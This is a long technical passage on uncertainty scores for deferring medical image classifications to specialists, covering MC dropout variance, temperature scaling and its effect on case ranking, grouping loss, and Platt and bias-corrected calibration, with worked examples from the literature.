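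Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, chosen to be as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training can be read as this kind of approximation for a model called a deep Gaussian process. On this reading, each random selection of units is one draw of the weights, and the variation between passes approximates the uncertainty about the weights. The method was attractive because it works on networks already trained with dropout.

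"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" illustrates the benefit of repeated noisy passes with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the range of the data, an ordinary network predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the average prediction was just as poor, but the predictions varied widely from pass to pass.

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that MC dropout approximates the posterior too poorly to be called Bayesian. If dropout can set each of a network's P weights to zero, it can produce at most 2^P versions of the network, all from one fitted set of weights. In a test with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 versions. None matched the model that generated the data, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero, while approximations based on normal distributions gave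 it a positive density. They also point out that dropout's approximate posterior always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has only one, and that users usually choose the dropout rate by hand, for example to maximise accuracy.

The zero-probability test is so strict that an ensemble of ten separately trained networks would fail it too, because the ensemble is also a finite list of models. A poor approximation to the posterior could still rank errors well. But given the objection, a clinic can't treat the Bayesian derivation alone as a guarantee that its network's dropout variance measures the uncertainty the training data left unresolved.

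### The case for deferring on disagreement

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a blurred scan. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right and, unlike aleatoric uncertainty, can be reduced with more training examples. If the Bayesian reading holds, the within-pass term measures aleatoric uncertainty and the variance measures epistemic uncertainty.

That is a reason to use variance in a clinic, because a specialist can supply missing knowledge but can't unblur a scan. Suppose the clinic has one appointment and must choose between scans A and B. The classifier has a 0.5 chance of error on A and a 0.1 chance on B. A is so ambiguous that the specialist would also be wrong half the time, but the specialist would certainly read B correctly. Deferring A leaves an expected 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 errors between the specialist and the classifier, while deferring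 B leaves 0.5. Using variance therefore leads to the better choice here, which is to defer B, although selective risk is lower when A is deferred because it ignores what happens to deferred scans.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the uncertainty within each pass is ambiguity that the specialist can't resolve either. But a network may give 0.5 on every pass because it never learned a feature that any radiologist would notice, and then scan A is the one to defer. The second is that disagreement between passes reflects missing knowledge, which researchers have tested more directly.

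### Does the disagreement shrink with more data?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that dropout variance at a fixed rate need not. Dropout training minimises an average loss over the examples. Copying the whole dataset many times does not change that average, so the best weights and the spread of the passes also stay the same. A Bayesian who treated each copy as a new observation would become much more certain. Osband and colleagues admit that the result is "somewhat contrived", since real new data are not copies and would change the weights.

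Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out a case that does not rely on copies. Their network adds up K weights, each of which dropout removes with probability d, and learns to predict a set of numbers with mean m. After training, the variance over passes is

K d (1 − d) m² / (K(1 − d) + d)²

In this formula, the variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the number it predicts, but not on the number of training examples or their noise. With 500 weights and a mean of 10, the formula gives 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki trained such networks on 3,200 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and again on numbers with a standard deviation of 10. They measured variances of 0.058 and 0.076 respectively at a rate of 0.2, and 0.214 and 0.249 at 0.5. The tenfold increase in noise therefore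 changed the variance far less than raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 did.

They found similar behaviour in a small network with several layers, but the variance disappeared when the target was a noisy constant and the last layer had a bias term (a fixed number added to the output). The network had set its weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, so dropout no longer affected the output. Without the bias term, the variance returned and was proportional to the dropout rate.

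*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) notes that critics doubt whether dropout can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and cites this failure to shrink as a reason.

Defenders reply that the dropout rate should not stay fixed. In *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017), the network learns a rate for each layer during training. One term in the training objective pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its influence weakens as the dataset grows. Gal and colleagues tested this on points scattered around a straight line with known noise. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread between passes also fell. Their estimate of the noise approached its true value.

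So the criticism applies mainly to the common practice of choosing one rate by hand. It also matters less for deferral than it first appears, because the clinic still defers the same scans if the variance is four times too large on every scan. The clinic needs the variance to be larger on scans where the network lacks relevant examples than on the others, and neither Osband and colleagues' proof nor Verdoja and Kyrki's formula establishes whether it is.

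### Dropout rate and number of passes

In Verdoja and Kyrki's simple network, raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies every variance by about four. A threshold set at the old rate would no longer be valid, but the predictions would keep the same order when ranked by variance. In a deep network, a different rate can change the order too, because the network learns different weights. Larger or smaller weights can also offset the rate's effect on the size of the variance. When Gal and Ghahramani trained one type of network on the carbon dioxide data with rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the spreads differed early in training but were almost the same by the end.

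*Rate-In* (2024) adjusts dropout rates at inference instead of during training, by limiting how much information dropout may destroy. On synthetic data at five noise levels, its uncertainty intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a constant rate of 0.1. The final rates barely depended on the starting ones, so the user doesn't have to guess a rate but must choose the limit on information loss. Narrower intervals help when predicting a number, but they don't show that the method would rank a classifier's errors better.

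Running more passes measures the disagreement between them more precisely, but does not reduce it. If the probabilities are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 47% of the true variance with 10 passes, 29% with 25 and 14% with 100. With 10 passes, the estimates could easily rank two scans in the wrong order if their true variances differ by a fifth.

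The average settles much sooner. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their average is about 0.03 with 10 passes and 0.01 with 100. Gal and Ghahramani found that 10 passes gave reasonable estimates on the carbon dioxide data, but they were drawing a curve with a band around it, which is less demanding than ranking thousands of similar scans.

### When disagreement tracks error

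Dropout variance often does rank errors well above chance, and there is a simple reason for it. Suppose there are two classes and dropout adds noise of the same small size to the difference between their logits on every scan. The softmax function is steep near a probability of 0.5 and flat near 0 and 1, so the same noise moves the probability a lot on a doubtful scan and hardly at all on a confident one. If the noise has standard deviation s, then approximately

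dropout variance = s² p² (1 − p)²

With s = 0.5, the variance is 0.016 when p is 0.5, 0.002 when p is 0.9 and 0.00002 when p is 0.99. Variance then puts scans in the same order as maximum class probability, and the extra passes have added nothing. Variance can improve on the top probability only if the noise differs between scans and is larger on those that the classifier gets wrong more often than the top probability suggests. (The formula also shows why dividing the logits by a temperature changes the variance.)

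Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, compared average and variance directly, for ensembles of networks as well as for dropout passes. Their theory covers two classes. It assumes that the outputs for each image follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and that α + β is the same for every image. The variance of the outputs is then

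p(1 − p) / (1 + α + β)

which depends only on the average. With unlimited networks, the two scores therefore give the same order. But the assumption excludes the one situation in which variance could help, where two images have the same average and different spreads.

Tan and colleagues argue that the average is more reliable than the variance when the number of networks is limited, because two images differ more in their averages than in their variances. The size of the gap isn't enough to show this, since multiplying every variance by 100 would widen the gap without changing how the images rank. The gap has to be compared with its sampling noise, and in at least one example that comparison supports their conclusion. With α + β = 2, ten networks, and two images whose average probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, the gap between the averages is about 1.7 times its standard error, while the gap between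 the variances is about 0.7 times its standard error.

Tan and colleagues used a classifier to sort retinal photographs by whether they needed referral for diabetic eye disease. A person would then review the most uncertain "no referral" results for missed disease. The researchers measured the share of reviewed images that were misses. With dropout, ranking by the average beat ranking by variance on their main test set in all 25 combinations of five training sets and five review rates. At a nominal review rate of 5% with the full training set, 23% of the images chosen by the average were misses, compared with 12% of those chosen by variance.

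Tan and colleagues also conclude that the average already finds many of the misses that variance finds. In the same setting, this is true of their ensembles of separately trained networks, where the average also found about three quarters of the misses found by variance, but not of dropout, where it found under a third. Dropout variance found 117 misses that the average had not, so it carried some different information. But finding them meant reviewing about 1,160 more images, a yield of 10%. Going further down the list ranked by the average, to the nominal 10% rate, was a better use of the reviewer's time because it yielded 16% on the additional images.

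Much of the disagreement between dropout passes was on easy images. Among the tenth of images with the highest variance, 58% had no disease when variance was measured with dropout, compared with 16% when it was measured with ensembles of separate networks. Tan and colleagues suspect that the dropout passes disagreed mostly because dropout is random, not because the images were hard to classify. This problem could not be seen in overall accuracy, since the networks they used for dropout all scored high on the test images. The result also suggests that variance across separately trained networks is a different and better signal than variance across dropout passes, even though both are called ensemble variance.

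### From 2017 to newer work

The comparison of maximum class probability with dropout variance for deferral goes back to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their dropout score was the variance over 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.5. Accounts of the outcome differ slightly. A peer review of the paper, posted online by NIPS (2017), describes maximum class probability as performing better. Geifman and colleagues wrote in 2018 that nobody had reported conclusive evidence on which of the common scores was best. *SelectiveNet* (2019), a paper on networks that learn when to abstain, cites the 2017 paper as having found the two scores similar, and found the same in its own tests on small photographs. None of these accounts reports that dropout variance performed better, and it needed 100 passes to do about as well as maximum class probability, which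 needs one.

Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, train networks to be certain when they are right and uncertain when they are wrong. They still regard MC dropout as a useful baseline, but they stress that its spread depends on design choices such as the dropout rate and which layers have dropout. They cite experiments in which dropout uncertainty was nearly uniform across inputs and did not rise in gaps between training examples or beyond their range. This is worse for deferral than a variance of the wrong overall size, because it would leave the order of the scans largely to chance. It also conflicts with the carbon dioxide example, where the spread did grow away from the data. Even there, the spread kept growing with one common activation function (the formula that each unit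 applies to its input) but levelled off with another.

Xu and colleagues think learned dropout rates solve only part of the problem, because *Concrete Dropout* learns one rate per layer rather than a separate uncertainty for each weight. They prefer variational networks that learn an uncertainty for each weight and are more uncertain where data are sparse. But these networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, and their usual training doesn't ensure that uncertainty is high on wrong predictions and low on correct ones. Xu and colleagues therefore add a training penalty for confident errors and for correct predictions with high uncertainty.

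## When temperature scaling changes the order of cases

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence without retraining the network. It divides all the logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The probabilities move closer together when T is above 1 and further apart when T is below 1. The highest logit stays the highest, so a single pass still predicts the same class. However, scaling can change which scans a clinic would defer, depending on the number of classes and the uncertainty score.

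### Fitting T by log-likelihood

Researchers normally choose T on labelled images that the network did not see in training. They look for the value that makes the true labels most probable, which is the same as minimising the average log loss:

average of −ln p_y, where p_y = exp(z_y / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

Here z₁ to z_K are the logits for one image and y is its true class. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the predicted class a logit 4 higher than the other on every held-out scan, and is right on 90% of the scans. Its confidence is then always 0.98. The log loss is lowest when the confidence is 0.90, which requires the scaled logits to differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. T is therefore 4/2.2, or about 1.8.

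Real logits vary from scan to scan, and one T has to serve them all. Setting the slope of the log loss to zero gives the condition that the best T satisfies:

average of z_y = average of (p₁z₁ + … + p_K z_K)

The right side is the average that the true class's logit would have if the probabilities were correct. In an overconfident network the right side is too large, and raising T reduces it. The condition involves only averages over the whole held-out set, so the fitting does not select for a better order of cases. Because the fitting minimises log loss, it does not guarantee a lower expected calibration error (ECE) either. Galil and colleagues found that scaling sometimes made the ECE worse.

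### Two classes and one pass

With two classes, let Δ be the gap between the higher logit and the lower one. Dividing both logits by T divides the gap by T, so

maximum class probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

At any fixed T, this probability rises with Δ, so scans stay in the same order at every temperature. For example, gaps of 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95 at T = 1, and 0.58 and 0.73 at T = 3. Entropy and the Gini score rank two-class predictions in the same order as maximum class probability, so their order does not change either. A clinic that scales a "refer" or "do not refer" classifier has to move its threshold, but can then defer the same patients as before.

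Methods that pass only the top probability through a rising curve keep cases in the same order, for any number of classes. Isotonic regression fits such a curve, except that it can have flat stretches, which create ties. Histogram binning creates many more ties because it replaces each confidence with the average accuracy of its bin. With 15 bins, a clinic has at most 15 different scores, and it must choose at random among the scans in the bin where its cut-off falls. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason.

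### Three or more classes

With more classes, the top probability depends on several gaps. Let g_k be the distance from the top logit down to the logit of class k. Then

maximum class probability = 1 / (1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−g_k / T) over all the other classes

Each term in S grows as T rises, but at its own rate, so the sums for two images can cross. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

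| Logits | Distances below the top logit | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At T = 1, a clinic with one appointment available would defer the second image, which has a close runner-up. At T = 3, it would defer the first, because the second image's distant third class still has less weight than the first image's two moderate rivals. The order is reversed at all temperatures above about 1.72. Bernhardt and colleagues' claim that temperature scaling never affects error detection is therefore wrong for three or more classes, although it holds for two.

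The order of the two images by entropy also reverses, but at about T = 0.53. Between T = 0.53 and T = 1.72, the choice of score determines which image goes to the specialist. At T = 1, for instance, the first image has both the higher entropy (0.98 nats against 0.79) and the higher top probability.

Temperature scaling reverses the order of two images when the two sums cross somewhere between 1 and the fitted T. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are rare because the sums are equal only at isolated temperatures. This claims too much, since the sums don't have to be equal at the fitted T itself. The number of pairs that reverse depends on the network.

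The number of classes does limit the room for reversals. S has K − 1 terms, and the largest is exp(−Δ / T), where Δ is again the gap between the top two logits. S must therefore lie between exp(−Δ / T) and K − 1 times that amount. It follows that if one image's gap exceeds another's by more than

T × ln(K − 1)

then the image with the larger gap has the higher top probability, whatever the remaining logits are. With two classes this margin is zero, which is the earlier proof again. At T = 1 it is 0.69 with three classes, 1.39 with five and 6.91 with 1,000. Any pair of images whose gaps differ by more than that keeps its order at every temperature from 1 downwards. A classifier with five disease grades therefore has much less room for reordering than an ImageNet classifier does.

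### Very low and very high temperatures

As T falls, the margin T × ln(K − 1) shrinks towards zero, and maximum class probability orders images by the gap between their top two logits. Cattelan and Silva derive the same limit. Entropy has it too. When T is small, all classes except the top two have almost no probability, and if the runner-up is unique the entropy is approximately

(1 + Δ / T) × exp(−Δ / T)

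This falls as the gap grows, so both scores end up in the order of the logit margin.

At high temperatures all the scaled logits are close to zero, where exp(x) is approximately 1 + x. If z̄ is the mean of an image's K logits, then

p_k ≈ 1/K + (z_k − z̄) / (K T)

Maximum class probability therefore orders images by the top logit minus the mean logit. For entropy, the first-order terms cancel because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. What remains is

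entropy ≈ ln K − V / (2T²)

where V is the variance of the image's logits. Entropy thus orders images by how widely their logits spread, with a wide spread counting as certainty. The Gini score gives the same order as entropy in this limit.

Suppose a classifier gives one image logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 and another image logits of 2.7, 2.7 and 0. At low temperatures, the second image is more uncertain by both entropy and maximum class probability, because its top two logits are equal. At high temperatures, it is still more uncertain by maximum class probability, because its top logit is 0.9 above the mean of its logits, compared with 1.0 for the first image. But entropy at high temperatures depends mainly on the variance of the logits, and a larger variance means lower entropy. The variance is 1.62 for the second image and 0.5 for the first, so the second image is more certain by entropy.

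Maximum class probability and entropy order cases more similarly as the temperature T falls and less similarly as it rises. With two classes the orders cannot diverge, because at high T they depend on the top logit minus the mean (Δ/2) and the variance of the logits (Δ²/4), which both increase with the gap Δ between the two logits. The temperature controls how much the unlikely classes affect the order. Lowering it helps when the small probabilities are mostly noise, and may hurt when they carry information about errors.

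### Several dropout passes

The two-class proof covers a single pass. For dropout variance, the order can change even with two classes. Let each image have two passes, and describe each pass by one number, the logit of "disease" minus the logit of "healthy":

| Logit difference in the two passes | Standard deviation at T = 1 | Standard deviation at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.042 |
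| 2 and 6 | 0.058 | 0.110 |

These are standard deviations of the probability of disease, and variances would rank the images the same way. At T = 1, the second image's passes lie on the flat part of the softmax curve, where different logits give similar probabilities. Dividing the logits by 3 reduces the logit differences to 0.67 and 2, where the curve is steeper. The order of the images changes at a temperature of about 1.39.

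The reversal does not improve the ranking here. The first image's average probability is 0.5 at every temperature, so on average the classifier favors neither class. The second image's average is 0.94 at T = 1 and 0.77 at T = 3. The clinic would still defer the second image first if it ranked the images by dropout variance at T = 3.

At very low temperatures, each dropout pass gives a probability of almost 0 or 1, so the variance depends only on how many passes favor each class. At very high temperatures, the variance is approximately the variance of the logit differences divided by 16T², so it depends on how far apart the passes are but not on how close they are to the decision boundary. Fitting T for calibration produces a measure between these two, without accounting for which one detects errors better.

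Whether temperature scaling changes the order of cases also depends on where T enters the calculation. Laves and colleagues divide the logits of each dropout pass by T, apply the softmax function and then average the probabilities. They fit T using the log-likelihood of that average. Changing T can then reorder even two-class cases ranked by their highest average probability. Suppose that, in two dropout passes, one image has logit differences of 0 and 6, and another has 1.5 both times. Their average probabilities of disease are 0.75 and 0.82 at T = 1, but 0.69 and 0.62 at T = 3.

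The predicted class can also change. Three passes with differences of −1, −1 and 4 give an average probability of disease of 0.51 at T = 1 and 0.41 at T = 0.5. A clinic that wants to keep its predictions unchanged can average the probabilities first and then apply T to the logarithms of the averages. With two classes, this preserves the order of cases by top average probability. The order by dropout variance stays the same too, because the clinic computes the variance from the unscaled passes.

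In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to label each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background, and deferred the most uncertain pixels. One uncertainty score was the mutual information over 30 dropout passes, and another was the variance over six flipped or rotated copies of the image. Temperature scaling of the network's outputs did not improve deferral with either score. The ECE also barely changed, staying at 0.038 for dropout and going from 0.037 to 0.039 for the copies. The fitted temperature was therefore probably close to 1, so the study is a weak test of what a larger temperature change would do.

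### The dispute over whether scaling helps

Temperature scaling can therefore change the order of cases, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether this improves deferral. Galil and colleagues applied it to their 523 ImageNet classifiers, ranked predictions by maximum class probability, and found that misclassification AUROC usually rose. The worst-scoring classifier families closed most of the gap to the middling ones. The gains came mostly from classifiers with a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse.

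Researchers mostly use temperature scaling to correct overconfidence, which requires a T above 1, but the classifiers whose order improved tended to be underconfident ones, which require a T below 1. The limits suggest an explanation, since a T below 1 moves the order towards the gap between the top two logits and reduces the influence of hundreds of unlikely classes, whereas a T above 1 increases that influence.

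Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. In each task, they held back a tenth of the training images to fit the temperature, T. Scaling with this T made error detection slightly worse. Even fitting T on the test images, which gives scaling an unfair advantage, improved error detection only negligibly.

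Their stronger evidence of harm concerns methods that improve calibration during training. Besides label smoothing, they tested mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. These are the results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs:

| Training method | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.0099 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 |
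| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 |

Mixup and label smoothing do harm by worsening the order of cases, not by causing more errors. Subtracting the excess AURC that Zhu and colleagues report from AURC gives the best value each network could have reached with its error rate. This is 0.0020 for ordinary training, 0.0017 for mixup and 0.0019 for label smoothing, which implies that all three error rates were close to 6%. Zhu and colleagues found that both methods lowered the confidence of correct predictions, so that it overlapped more with the confidence of errors.

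But results with focal loss cast doubt on the claim that calibration itself does the harm. Focal loss gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies well. On this network it cut the ECE from 4.1% to 1.6% and left the AUROC almost unchanged, while mixup cut the ECE only to 3.0% and lowered the AUROC more. Softened labels therefore look like a better explanation than calibration, and Cattelan and Silva also consider them the most likely cause of some ImageNet networks' poor confidence estimates. The harm also varies with the data, since label smoothing lowered the same network's AUROC by nine points on CIFAR-10 but only about two on CIFAR-100.

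Rabanser and Papernot tested whether temperature scaling brings a classifier's ranking of cases closer to a perfect one, which puts all the errors last. Their selective-classification gap is the accuracy on the kept cases under the perfect ranking minus the accuracy under the classifier's own ranking. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of 196 car models, with five random starts for each. Temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap the most.

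They attribute the gap to several causes, including ambiguous labels, a network too weak for the task, too little data and a poor ranking. Temperature scaling can address only the poor ranking, and it can use only the logits to do so, while an ensemble adds information from other networks.

### Fitting T to deferral instead

Cattelan and Silva took a more direct approach and chose the temperature that gave the lowest AURC. AURC has no useful slope to follow, so they tried every value from 0.01 to 3 in steps of 0.01 on their 5,000 tuning images. The best temperature was generally below 1. Normalised AURC on the other 45,000 images was as follows, where 0 is a perfect order and 1 a random one:

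| Network and score | No scaling | T fitted to likelihood | T fitted to AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, maximum class probability | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| VGG16, entropy | 0.197 | 0.206 | 0.184 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, maximum class probability | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL, entropy | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.194 |

On EfficientNet-V2-XL, fitting the temperature to AURC reduced normalised AURC by more than half, while fitting it to likelihood reduced it by about a fifth. Fitting to AURC also made entropy perform as well as maximum class probability, as expected in the low-temperature limit. The logit margin scores 0.194 on this network without tuning, so tuning the temperature mostly recovered an order already present in the top two logits.

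In EfficientNet-B3, the temperature fitted to AURC reduced the combined probability of the classes ranked 100th and below from about twice that of the second-ranked class to 0.005 times that.

VGG16 has the same 1,000 classes, but scaling did not improve maximum class probability. Fitting the temperature by likelihood made entropy slightly worse, and fitting it to AURC only brought entropy level with unscaled maximum class probability. Having many classes is therefore not enough for scaling to help. The network must also order cases poorly in a way that reweighting the logits can repair. Cattelan and Silva found that at least one method of reweighting could improve 58 of their 84 networks.

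Across all 84, with losses again counted as zero, the average gain in normalised AURC for maximum class probability was 0.037 when T was fitted to likelihood and 0.058 when T was fitted to AURC. For entropy the gains were 0.016 and 0.059, so its gain depends much more on what T is fitted to.

These results suggest that the studies disagree less than they seem to. With two classes and one forward pass, Bernhardt and colleagues are right whatever the network and the fitting target. With more classes, the training recipe seems to decide whether scaling can help. Zhu and colleagues tested scaling on networks whose unscaled confidence was already a strong score, and Rabanser and Papernot also trained their baseline networks with ordinary methods. Galil and colleagues and Cattelan and Silva used finished networks from public collections, which include many with newer training recipes and underconfident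 outputs. The fitting target then determines how much of the possible gain a clinic gets. This explanation fits the published numbers, but none of these studies varied all three factors on the same networks.

A clinic that fits T to AURC gives up some calibration. For ImageNet classifiers, Cattelan and Silva report an ECE of 0.131 without scaling, 0.030 with T fitted to likelihood and 0.104 with T fitted to AURC. The clinic can rank scans with the T fitted to AURC and show doctors probabilities from the T fitted to likelihood, since both leave the predicted class unchanged.

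Fitting to AURC also needs more labelled data, because the result depends on where a limited number of errors fall in the list. When Cattelan and Silva cut the tuning set from 5,000 images to 500, the average gain for maximum class probability fell from 0.058 to 0.052, and it varied about ten times as much between random splits. With unlimited data, fitting to AURC could never do worse than no scaling, as long as T = 1 is among the values tried, but fitting to likelihood still could.

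Very low temperatures also cause a practical problem. With T fitted to AURC, entropy on EfficientNet-V2-XL matched the logit margin in normalised AURC, but its AUROC averaged only 0.68, compared with 0.86 for the margin, and varied widely between splits. Rounding is a likely cause. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 2 between the top two logits becomes 200, and the resulting entropy can be too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Many confident predictions would then be tied. Ranking by the logit margin gives the same order without this risk.

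Cattelan and Silva's best method scales each image's logits separately. It subtracts their mean, divides them by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence. The average gain was 0.069, and the normalised AURC on EfficientNet-V2-XL was 0.169. The method cannot work with two classes, because the centred logits are always Δ/2 and −Δ/2, where Δ is the difference between the two logits. Their overall size is proportional to |Δ|, so the division gives every image the same score.

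### Calibrated on average, wrong within groups

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy across all cases given the same confidence, and those cases can be very different. The calibrated classifier in the earlier example gave equal numbers of sharp and blurred images a confidence of 0.8, but it was right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones, so its confidence was off by 15 points for both groups.

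Grouping loss measures this hidden variation. It is the variance of the true chance of being right among cases with the same confidence, averaged over all confidence levels. It forms part of an exact decomposition of the squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error:

average squared difference = calibration loss + grouping loss + noise

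Calibration loss is the squared gap between confidence and average accuracy at each confidence level. Noise is the loss that would remain if the classifier reported the true chance for every image. In the example, the calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225, and the noise is 0.1375, for a total of 0.16. ECE and similar measures approximate only the calibration loss, so they can be zero however large the grouping loss is.

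Grouping loss can also put cases in the wrong order. Suppose the same 15-point errors occur at other confidence levels. A blurred image with a confidence of 0.9 is then right 75% of the time, and a sharp one with a confidence of 0.7 is right 85% of the time. If blurred and sharp images are equally common at each level, the classifier is still perfectly calibrated. But a clinic with one appointment would defer the sharp image and keep the prediction for the blurred one, which is more likely to be wrong.

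With two classes and one forward pass, a single temperature cannot separate images that have the same confidence, because the gap between their logits is also the same. With more classes, scaling can separate images that have the same top probability but different probabilities for the other classes. This helps only if the difference happens to be related to errors, and scaling can never separate images with identical logits.

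Using separate temperatures for sharp and blurred images could change how images in one group rank against those in the other, even with two classes. The clinic would have to know which group each new image belongs to and have enough labelled errors in both groups to fit the two temperatures. Multicalibration extends the idea by requiring confidence to match accuracy within many overlapping groups, including groups defined by the network's internal features.

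Rabanser and Papernot measured how much information about a network's errors is present in its internal features but missing from its confidence. They trained a small second network to predict the errors from those features and compared the squared error of its predictions with that of the main network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially, both for ordinary maximum class probability and after temperature scaling, and it grew even more on the car photographs. Temperature scaling removes much of the calibration loss, so most of the advantage remaining after scaling was probably grouping loss. With ensembles of five networks, the advantage stayed near zero on all three datasets.

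## Class-bias correction and changes in disease prevalence

A single temperature scales every class's logit by the same factor, so it cannot correct a classifier that gives one disease too much probability and another too little. Class-bias correction can, because it adds a separate constant to each class's logit. With only two classes, it can also change which scans a clinic defers, unlike temperature scaling of a single pass.

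### Platt scaling and its extensions

John Platt proposed the two-class version in 1999. Let d be the logit of "disease" minus the logit of "healthy". Then

probability of disease = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × d + b)))

The slope a and the intercept b are fitted on held-out labelled images, usually by minimising log loss. If b is zero, the method is temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, extend the idea to any number of classes. Their bias-corrected temperature scaling turns an image's logits z into

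probabilities = softmax(z / T + b)

where T is one temperature for all classes and b is a list with one constant per class. With two classes only the difference between the constants matters, and the method becomes Platt scaling. Vector scaling also gives each class its own multiplier, so the logit of class k becomes w_k × z_k + b_k. For a classifier with five disease grades, temperature scaling fits one number, the bias-corrected version six and vector scaling ten. (One constant is always redundant, because adding the same number to every logit changes nothing.)

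### What the constants correct

When the constants minimise log loss, they satisfy a simple condition for every class:

average of p_k = share of the held-out images that belong to class k

Class-bias corrections remove any gap between the average probability the classifier gives a class and how common that class is. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number and meets only one condition, which does not guarantee that the two match for every class.

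Suppose a two-class classifier has d = 1 on half of the scans and d = −1 on the other half. It predicts disease for the first half and is right on 60% of them. It predicts healthy for the second half and is right on 90%. Disease is therefore present in 35% of all scans, but the average predicted probability of disease is 50% at every temperature, because the probabilities for d = 1 and d = −1 always add up to 100%.

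Temperature scaling would set T to 0.91, which gives every scan a confidence of 0.75. That equals the overall accuracy, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the confidence is 15 points too high for one half of the scans and 15 points too low for the other. Platt scaling fits a slope of 1.30 and an intercept of −0.90, which gives the correct confidences of 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose a clinic can defer half of its scans. After temperature scaling, all the scans are tied, so the clinic has to choose at random, and the error rate on the remaining scans is still 25%. After Platt scaling, it can defer the less certain half, which reduces the error rate on the rest to 10%.

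Real networks have this kind of error too. On CIFAR-10, Alexandari and colleagues compared average predictions with true class shares on new images from the same source. Temperature scaling, and vector scaling without its constants, each left a significantly larger gap than either method with constants. This suggests that the constants reduce the gap, since extra flexibility alone did not close it. For a network that grades retinal photographs from 0 to 4, the ECE was 8.7% without calibration, 3.9% after temperature scaling and 2.1% after bias-corrected temperature scaling.

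### An intercept reorders two-class cases

With two classes, the confidence in a single prediction depends on how far its logit difference is from zero, the point where the probability is 0.5. An intercept moves that point. Suppose two scans have logit differences of −1 and 1.5, and the fitted intercept is −1:

| Logit difference | Distance from boundary | Confidence | After adding −1 | New distance | New confidence |
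|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.73 | −2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

A clinic with one appointment would defer the first scan before the correction and the second scan after it. It would make the same choices if it ranked the scans by entropy or the Gini score.

On the original scale, the correction moves the boundary from 0 to −b/a, which is 1 here. Two scans swap places exactly when the midpoint of their logit differences lies between the old and new boundaries. The midpoint here is 0.25, so they swap. Scans with differences of 2 and 3 would keep their order.

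If the clinic applies the correction to every dropout pass, the ranking of scans by dropout variance can also change, because the intercept determines which scans are on the steep part of the softmax curve.

Whether the new order is better depends on whether the constants are right, and also on what the clinic is trying to improve.

The constants may also change the predicted class, so a before-and-after comparison can mix better predictions with better ordering. With the intercept of −1, every scan with a logit difference between 0 and 1 switches from "disease" to "healthy". To measure the change in ordering alone, researchers can keep the old predictions and rank each scan by the corrected probability of its old predicted class. A scan with a difference of 0.5 keeps the label "disease", but its corrected probability of disease is only 0.38, so it goes near the front of the queue for the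 specialist.

### When a disease becomes more common

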